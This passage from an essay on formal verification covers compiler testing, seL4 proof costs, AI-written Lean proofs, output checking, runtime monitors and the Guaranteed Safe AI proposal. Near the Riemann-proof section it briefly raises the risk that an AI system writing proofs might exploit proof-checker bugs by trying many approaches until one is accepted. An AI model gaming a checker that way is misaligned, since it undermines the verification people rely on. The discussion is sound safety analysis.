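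Removing errors one at a time works because some errors show up almost immediately and others almost never do. Hoare estimated how many of the rare errors remain in a mature system. Suppose that users report 100 new errors a year and each would occur only once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 500,000 such errors. Correcting every reported error for 1,000 years would remove 100,000 and reduce the error rate by only a fifth, so it may be better to leave these errors alone.

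This is the best evidence in conventional software for premise 2 of the warning, that the method without a guarantee is wrong so rarely that its users lose nothing. But this evidence depends on people using programs in predictable ways. An attacker who searches for the 500,000 errors will find some of them, just as Albrecht and colleagues found composites that pass a weak primality test. Much of Hoare's explanation also doesn't apply to neural networks. Reviewers can't read a trained network line by line, and engineers usually can't trace a wrong answer to one faulty part and replace it.

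Hoare still advised researchers to use proof on the parts of large systems where tests can miss errors for years, such as the rules that stop two processes from changing the same data at once.

### Testing a compiler that has a proof

A compiler translates a program into machine code and usually rearranges the program to make it faster. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, if compilation succeeds and the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the resulting code behaves as the source program prescribes.

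Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this compiler alongside ten others. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returns true.

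"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in its main open-source rival, LLVM. Every compiler tested, including several that engineers use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. However, about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed no errors in its verified middle part, where all the other compilers had some.

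The result is evidence against premise 2, since developers had tested all of these compilers and still missed hundreds of bugs. It is less clear how much the bugs mattered. *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (Lipton, 2019) discusses a later study by Michaël Marcozzi and colleagues, which found that such bugs rarely affect ordinary applications. Readers pointed out that user-reported bugs affected even fewer applications.

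John Regehr, who had worked on Csmith, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no mistranslation. GCC and LLVM's C compiler did almost as well with optimisations turned off, making one error between them. But CompCert produces faster code than they do in that mode, and they start to make mistakes when they optimise.

### Where CompCert failed

CompCert had bugs outside the verified part. Yang and colleagues found six that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. The main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the processor. The model omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits, so the proof allowed an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code,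 rejected it.

A proof's trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined CompCert's in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They describe a bug in the unverified code that expands a memory-copy command into instructions. On four types of processor, it could silently produce wrong code. They also found incorrect statements about which registers (the processor's small internal stores) certain commands overwrite. These seem to have done no harm, but if a developer had added an optimisation that relied on them, its proof would have gone through even though the code was wrong.

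A verified compiler can contain unverified parts. In CompCert, the register allocator, which decides where the processor keeps each value, has no proof of its own. A verified checker examines its result, and the compiler stops if the result is wrong. Verifying the checker is much easier than proving that the allocator always works, and developers can replace the allocator without writing a new proof.

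Framatome, a maker of nuclear reactors, uses the same idea in systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks, such as adders and switches, and the signals between them.
2. An unverified generator turns the diagram into C code.
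3. An independent program, which shares no code with the generator, checks that every block and connection in the diagram appears in the code and the other way round. It also checks that each block runs before the blocks that use its result.
4. CompCert compiles the code only if this check succeeds.

The compiled code was slower than it could have been, mainly because of the memory-copy command where the earlier bug had occurred. Berard and Kreckel move the expansion of that command into the verified part of a CompCert variant, which makes the code faster and leaves less of the compiler to be trusted without proof. Framatome's engineers accepted slower code in return for a proof, which is evidence against premise 3, that users take the cheaper method even when the guarantee is available.

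### What a proof costs per line

The best records of the cost of a software proof come from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Klein (2014) and colleagues published the effort in person-years:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
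| Proof that a prototype meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code matches the prototype | 3 |
| Later proofs about security | 4.1 |
| Later proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. With the tools in place, the team expected a similar kernel to take eight person-years, or $127 per line. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high level of security without such a proof.

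Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since 2009. In the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations, in the start-up code and in assumptions about the hardware. The project therefore still runs hundreds of tests for every change. Some check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

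This contradicts the claim that verifying useful systems is impossible, but the objection about change was partly right. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months of proof work. A program rechecks all the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that need repair, so the team does not have to start again.

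Size is the bigger problem. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, reports more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C and says that the effort grows roughly with the square of the program's size. If so, a system of ten million lines, a thousand times larger than seL4, would take a million times as much work, or about 11 million person-years. The team's remedy was Cogent, a language that generates C code and part of the proof. In a first trial on a file system, it reduced the effort from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines.

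Verified code has reached more people through cryptography than through any other field. HACL\*, a verified library written mainly by researchers at Inria and Microsoft, has been part of Firefox since 2017. Since 2025 it has also provided all the standard hash functions in Python. Its proofs show that the code computes the right function, uses memory safely and does not leak secrets through its running time. Cryptographic functions suit verification because their specifications are short formulas that hardly ever change, and because attackers look for the rare inputs that tests miss. Cryptographers who accept a number as prime after a probabilistic test may therefore still want a proof that their arithmetic code is correct.

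### Proofs written by AI

Most of the cost in these examples is the labour of a few specialists, and AI can now do much of that work. A mistake by the AI does not make the result less reliable, because the proof checker rejects any proof with a wrong step. Demand for proofs has also grown. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) argues that programmers understand less of their own systems when AI agents write the code, so they need another reason to trust it.

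Measurements from 2025 show quick progress from a low starting point. In May, Zhe Ye and colleagues published *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks but completed only 4% of the proofs in a single attempt. In September, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in most of the proof steps. They managed 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the proof has to be more explicit. On the easier task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

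These figures are out of date. In 2026 AI agents wrote the verified SAT solver checkers described earlier, and the largest machine-written proofs are now in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recalls that Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, and that later large mathematical projects needed teams of volunteers. By September 2026 people no longer had to write Lean themselves. Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the post says this "hardly caused a stir".

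### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, on which Miller's primality test depends, is the most extreme example so far. Alpöge published it only in Lean and wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it inappropriate to publish something so unreadable.

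Mathematicians could accept it anyway because of the way Lean works. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules. It doesn't matter how the author found the steps, so nobody needed a guarantee about Claude. Rubinstein describes his checks of the 175,187 files:

- He compiled all of them and searched the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.
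- He listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.
- He ran every file through Lean's kernel again.
- He had a second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, check the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on.

All of this took a day. People still had to read the statements of the five theorems to check that they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. This is the specification problem again, but here the specification is short and mathematicians have agreed on it for more than a century.

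Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. At the seL4 team's pace, 17 million lines would take roughly 900 person-years, and 76,000 would take about four.

Six kernels accepted the shorter version. Using several is sensible because kernels have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. They were not very worried, since a programmer is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident. That is less reassuring when an AI system writes the proof, trying many approaches until the checker accepts one.

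DeMillo and colleagues ridiculed almost exactly this scenario, in which a very long proof that nobody has read comes with a message that it is correct. They were wrong to think that nobody would have good reason to believe it. But Lipton's point still holds that a proof should also explain. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with AI systems still relies on thirteen unproved statements at its central step, and Alpöge intends to spend his time understanding the argument and explaining it to others.

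### Checking the output instead of the network

The Riemann proof suggests a way around the difficulty of verifying large networks. Nobody can prove much about a model with a trillion parameters, but if the model outputs a proof, or a program with a proof, a checker can examine that output regardless of the model's size. Framatome's code generator and CompCert's register allocator are also unverified components whose output is checked.

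The approach works only if a program can check the output and rejecting a bad output does no harm. Commenting on Lipton's post about compiler bugs, a reader pointed out that a compiler can stop when a check fails, but the software that steers a rocket can't. A network that controls a machine therefore needs a safe action to fall back on.

Engineers can also prove properties of the code around the network. A runtime monitor is a small program that watches a system and raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that proves a monitor's C code matches the rules its designers wrote. The tool still relies on an ordinary compiler, Clang, to translate that code correctly, and its developers plan to reconsider CompCert to remove this assumption. A verified monitor reliably detects the violations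 its rules describe, but someone still has to write rules that cover the dangerous cases, and the alarm has to come early enough.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extended this idea to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a proof that other people can check. For a system that follows the plan $\pi$, a typical guarantee would be

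$$P_W(\pi \text{ violates } S) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the world model, $S$ is the specification and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable probability of harm.

Bak and Tran's work on collision avoidance has the same structure on a small scale. Their world model was a set of assumptions, such as an intruder that flies straight, so the proof does not cover an intruder that turns. Their specification was the absence of collisions, and their verifier was a backward search.

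Critics object mainly to the world model, as in the Alignment Forum essay on the limits of formal verification. For example, a proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have. The history of verified software supports this objection. Processors are artificial and come with manuals, yet CompCert's developers still described some of them incorrectly, and seL4's remaining defects include wrong assumptions about hardware. Specifying "harm" is at least as difficult as describing a processor correctly.

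Supporters reply that they don't promise certainty. The world model can include probabilities and several competing hypotheses. The proposal also ranks each of its three components by strength, so a developer can start with a weaker version and improve it. A system with a narrow task, such as running a power grid, needs only a model of that task. AI could also help write the models and specifications, which people would then review. These are good answers for narrow systems, but they help less with a general assistant, because its conversations can touch on almost anything, and a world model that left something out could make a dangerous answer look safe.

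The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, train AI systems to produce solutions with proofs, and try out the combination in industry. By 2025 ARIA was funding teams working on the languages and possible applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials. Operators of energy networks already use mathematical models of their equipment, so the objection about the world model is weaker there than in medicine.
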